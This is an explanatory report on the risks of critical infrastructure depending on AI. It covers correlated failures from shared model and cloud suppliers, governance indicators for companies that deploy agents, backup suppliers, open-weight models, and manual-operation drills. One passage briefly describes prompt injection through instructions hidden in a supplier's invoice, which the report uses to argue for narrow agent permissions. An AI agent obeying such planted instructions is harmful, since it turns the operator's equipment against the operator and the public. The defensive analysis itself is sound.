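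Contractors can still work remotely if they must first log in to a protected gateway with multi-factor authentication. Suppose a gateway costs €500 and France had 3,000 exposed sites. Gateways for all of them would have cost €1.5 million, less than a tenth of even a €20 million loss, plus the time to set them up. But thousands of separate businesses would have had to spend the money, and each could assume attackers would probably choose somebody else. A large chain can require gateways in its maintenance contracts, while an independent butcher is more likely to depend on the contractor to suggest one.

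Gateways don't protect a shop if attackers break into its contractor. The blood service says the November attack reached it through a company that provides its refrigeration equipment. Customers should ask how their contractors protect their own systems, and give each contractor access only to the equipment it maintains.

Cooling Post also recommends separating building equipment from the company's office network, changing factory passwords and installing updates promptly. Separate networks would have done little to protect French controllers that anyone could reach from outside, but they are more useful against intruders who enter through an office computer and then look for a route to the machinery. As in hospitals, the main cost is skilled labour.

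Spare parts would also have saved little food in France, where most controllers needed new settings rather than replacement. They matter more after an attack like the one in Poland. A utility with 40 identical remote units may need only two spares when units wear out one at a time, but attackers can damage all 40 in one night, and the manufacturer may no longer make that model. Buying 40 spares would be expensive, so the utility might keep enough for its most important sites and train staff to operate the others by hand until replacements arrive.

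## Critical infrastructure that runs on AI

The French refrigeration controllers followed settings that technicians had chosen. Electricity grids, transport systems and telephone networks are starting to rely on AI for such decisions, so they can now fail because a model is wrong or unavailable, even if nobody attacks them. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

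### The Carnegie argument

Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber attacks ever since. They argue that the stakes are higher now, because a failed model at a bank might send an unneeded fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility could cut off power or water. This understates the risk at banks, since a model that wrongly blocked every payment would do far more harm than a false alert. The comparison still gives utilities good reason to be careful.

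AI and infrastructure also depend on each other, because data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. Suppose a storm blacks out a region, and the grid operator uses an AI model to plan which customers to reconnect first. If the model runs in a data centre in the same region and its backup generators run out of fuel, the operator loses the model before everyone is reconnected.

The paper also predicts that AI will gradually replace workers, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. This is probably the most important difference from the 1990s, because a utility can disconnect a pump from the internet in an afternoon but needs months or years to rebuild a control-room crew.

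AI may also be least reliable in an emergency. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that systems built to handle ordinary variation struggle with cascading failures that go beyond the assumptions they were trained under. A model could therefore work well for years and go wrong in the first serious crisis.

There is some evidence that safeguards in finance are lagging. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) cites a European Central Bank figure that roughly 90% of significant euro-area banks use AI. This overstates how much they depend on it, because a bank that uses AI only to sort complaints counts the same as one that uses it to approve payments. When US regulators revised their guidance on the risks of banks' models in April 2026, they left out generative AI and AI agents, the systems that are changing fastest. Banks still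 have general duties to manage risk.

### Who would have to act

Pendleton and colleagues address their recommendations to all branches of the US federal and state governments, and to businesses and non-governmental bodies. They draw on established ways of introducing new technology into critical systems, and they want action before mistakes become too expensive to reverse. They think the current rush of investment in AI can bear the cost. Acting early keeps that cost down, since a manual control is much cheaper to include in the plans for a pumping station than to add afterwards.

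One of the three, Bob Kolasky, used to lead the risk management centre at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps protect infrastructure. His separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI needs to run. He is an executive at Exiger, which sells AI tools for managing supplier risk, so he has a commercial interest in institutions taking this advice.

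Several other proposals from 2026 assign particular jobs to particular bodies. ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants the United States to treat AI as a critical infrastructure sector, like energy or water. CISA would be the lead agency, according to Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report on operational technology, makes 18 recommendations after discussions with nearly 70 participants. These are some of the main proposals:

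| Proposal | Who would carry it out | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector | The President | ARI |
| Set basic security requirements for the sector | The executive, with powers from Congress | ARI |
| Protect old equipment that can't be patched; fund operators short of money | Congress and the Administration | OT Cyber Coalition |
| Designate critical AI providers, as the EU does with technology suppliers in finance | Financial supervisors | Rodríguez Fernández |
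| Test any frontier model offered to the most important banks before they use it | AISI and CAISI | Rodríguez Fernández |

Securing AI companies would help everyone who depends on them, though it would do little for a water company whose model is working but gives bad advice. Testing the model is more useful in that case, because it can catch a fault before many institutions share it.

Some faults will get through anyway. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends that companies and governments commit in advance to shared procedures and permanent forums for coordination, as they do in nuclear safety and pandemic planning. For example, an AI supplier might promise to warn every utility it serves within an hour of finding a dangerous fault.

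### Defending with AI creates new dependence

Institutions have good reason to use AI for defence. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) describes a coalition's report that cites CISA warnings that attackers are using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers. The coalition wants to help operators defend this equipment with AI, and UK supervisors have told banks to consider automated defences. But each institution that follows this advice adds another important supplier, often one that other institutions also use.

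The best figures on this come from finance. In a 2024 Bank of England survey cited by Rodríguez Fernández, the top three providers supplied 44% of the outside AI models that UK financial firms used, up from 18% in 2022. The survey is two years old, and the figures exclude models that firms built themselves.

A few companies also provide much of the computing that runs the models. In 2025, Amazon had about 30% of the global cloud market, Microsoft 21% and Google 13%. Some of these companies are also tied to model developers. Microsoft has a $13 billion stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has large commitments to Anthropic. *Cloud Reassurance* (2024) examined dependence on a few cloud companies. In October 2025, *Long unheeded calls for global ratification of cloud reassurance framework need reassertion* (Seow, 2025) reported that Amazon's US-East region had just had its fourth outage in five years.

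### Ten water companies and one model

Sharing a supplier doesn't make any single institution's service less reliable. It makes failures happen together, which is why people call them correlated.

Suppose ten water companies each use an AI model to run their pumps, and any given model is unavailable on 1% of days. In one case, all ten companies use the same model. In the other, they use five models, with two companies on each, and the models fail independently:

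| Days per year | One model | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| An average company loses its AI | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| At least one company loses its AI | 3.7 | 18 |
| Four or more companies lose their AI | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| All ten companies lose their AI | 3.7 | Almost none |

With five models, problems are far more frequent than with one, but each usually affects only two companies, and the other eight can lend them engineers or pipe water across a boundary. With one model, a problem affects all ten companies at once, so none is left to help. If the region can cope with up to three companies in trouble, it is overwhelmed almost four days a year with one model and about one day every three years with five.

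The benefit disappears quickly if the models aren't independent. Suppose all five run on the same cloud, which fails on one day in a thousand. All ten companies then lose their AI together about once every three years, whichever models they chose.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. Rodríguez Fernández points out that models with similar designs, data or training methods tend to react to a shock in similar ways. Five models trained on the same records of mild winters might all run the pumps badly in a severe one. Such mistakes are harder to notice than an outage, because companies whose models all give the same wrong answer may take the agreement as a sign that they are right.

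### What companies that deploy agents could do

Companies that turn models into agents and sell them to utilities can prevent some of this harm. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Gandhi and colleagues designed for countries, to judge such companies. The adapted version has 16 indicators, mostly drawn from expert recommendations on managing the risks of agents.

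Suppose a software company sells water companies an agent that schedules pumps and orders chemicals. To do well on the main indicators, it would have to:

- give the agent its own identity and narrow permissions, such as changing pump times but not chemical doses;
- let customers stop the agent immediately, and keep a record of everything it does;
- send risky decisions, such as draining a reservoir, to a person;
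- have a procedure for undoing the agent's mistakes and compensating people they harm;
- test the agent before selling it, and pay outsiders to look for dangerous behaviour;
- set limits in advance on what it will let agents do;
- report accidents and near misses publicly.

Narrow permissions are especially valuable because agents can be fooled. An attacker might hide instructions in a supplier's invoice, and the agent might follow them. If the agent has no permission to change chemical doses, the attacker can't use it to change them.

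Simons and colleagues applied the indicators to 21 public Microsoft documents. Microsoft did best in areas where safety also helps sell products, such as agent identities, testing and security tools. The documents were weaker on firm limits, emergency shutdown, repairing harm to others and disclosing incidents. Many of the most dangerous uses triggered an internal notification instead of a ban, and the guidance left much of the responsibility for safe use to customers. A large bank may be able to handle this, but a small water company probably can't test an agent properly.

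The trial covers only what one company has published. The company may have other commitments that it keeps private, and its published ones may not work in practice. Counting mentions would also have been misleading, because passages about risk thresholds were the most common, with 25 matches, yet firm limits were one of the weak points. Nobody has yet shown that companies with better results on these indicators have fewer accidents. Customers may learn more by asking for a contract that specifies how quickly they can stop the agent and who pays for damage.

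### A second supplier

The simplest way for an institution to depend less on one AI supplier is to have another ready. It has to connect both to its systems, test both, and regularly send some real work to the backup to find problems before an emergency. It also needs to check whether both suppliers use the same cloud.

A backup supplier may also lack the capacity to take on a failed supplier's customers. Suppose one supplier serves 60% of a country's utilities and another serves 20%. If the larger one fails and all its customers switch to the smaller one, the smaller one has four times its normal load and may fail too. Utilities could reduce this risk by reserving capacity in advance, but they would have to pay for it all year.

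A second supplier is also little help against wrong answers unless somebody compares the two models' answers. When the answers differ, a person still has to decide which is right.

### A downloaded model as a backup

An institution can also keep an open-weight model on its own machines. The model works without an internet connection, and nobody can withdraw access to it the way the US government withdrew access to two Anthropic models in June. It also stays the same until the institution changes it, so old test results remain useful. After the July break-in, Hugging Face recommended having such a model ready.

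The institution has to buy suitable computers, employ someone who can maintain the model, and install fixes itself. It can save money by using a smaller model for only the most important tasks. Some governments may also object to running part of a power grid on models from Chinese companies, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every utility picks the same open-weight model, a single outage would no longer affect them all, but any flaw in the model still would.

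Models with published weights reduce institutions' dependence on a few closed suppliers, but they also help attackers. The argument for open release is that without it, every institution that can't build its own models would have to rely on those suppliers, any of which could fail or raise its prices. A hospital that refuses to use a published model also loses a backup without making anyone safer, because criminals will have the model anyway. The argument against open release is that a criminal can start using a new model on the day it appears, while a utility may need months to buy machines and test it. Institutions also have other ways to reduce their dependence, and a developer can't take back published weights.

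There is a strong case for using an already public model as a backup. Whether a developer should publish a more powerful one depends partly on what the backup needs to do. Scheduling pumps doesn't require skill at writing exploits, so a model with little hacking ability could provide most of the benefit. A security team's backup is a harder case because it needs hacking skill, but an older model that attackers already have may be good enough to keep the team working through an outage of a few days.

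### Staff who can work without AI

People can take over when every model is unavailable or wrong, provided they still know how to do the work. According to The IT Nerd, the coalition's report cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. Other organisations might manage a reduced service, and the survey asked about manual operations in general, not about losing AI. The 15% figure is likely to fall if AI replaces the people who have these skills.

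Keeping enough trained people to work without AI reduces what an institution saves by using it. Suppose a control room needs eight operators to run its pumps by hand but only three with AI, and each operator costs £60,000 a year. The AI appears to save £300,000 a year. If the company keeps two extra operators and spends £15,000 a year training three employees from other departments to help in an emergency, the saving falls to £165,000. The AI may still be worth buying, but the £300,000 estimate leaves out the cost of a backup.

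People are too slow for some work, such as cutting off an intruder within seconds. The backup could be a simple automatic rule, such as one that blocks all outside connections if the pressure in a pipe passes a fixed limit. The rule will sometimes block a technician by mistake, but it doesn't need an AI supplier.

### Rehearsing a shutdown

An institution can test these backups by switching the AI off. A water company might start with an hour on a mild day, when demand is low, and work up to two days. Staff may discover that the software they use to call in off-duty operators depends on the same model.

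They also need to practise stopping an agent safely. If it is halfway through moving water from one pump to another, an immediate stop could leave both pumps off. The supplier should specify what state the equipment will be in after a stop, and the company should check this on a pump it can spare.

These exercises could interrupt the service, so managers may prefer to hold them only on paper. But a paper exercise won't show how long the staff would cope without AI. If a real test shows that the service starts to suffer after nine hours, the company knows that its backup has to be running by then.
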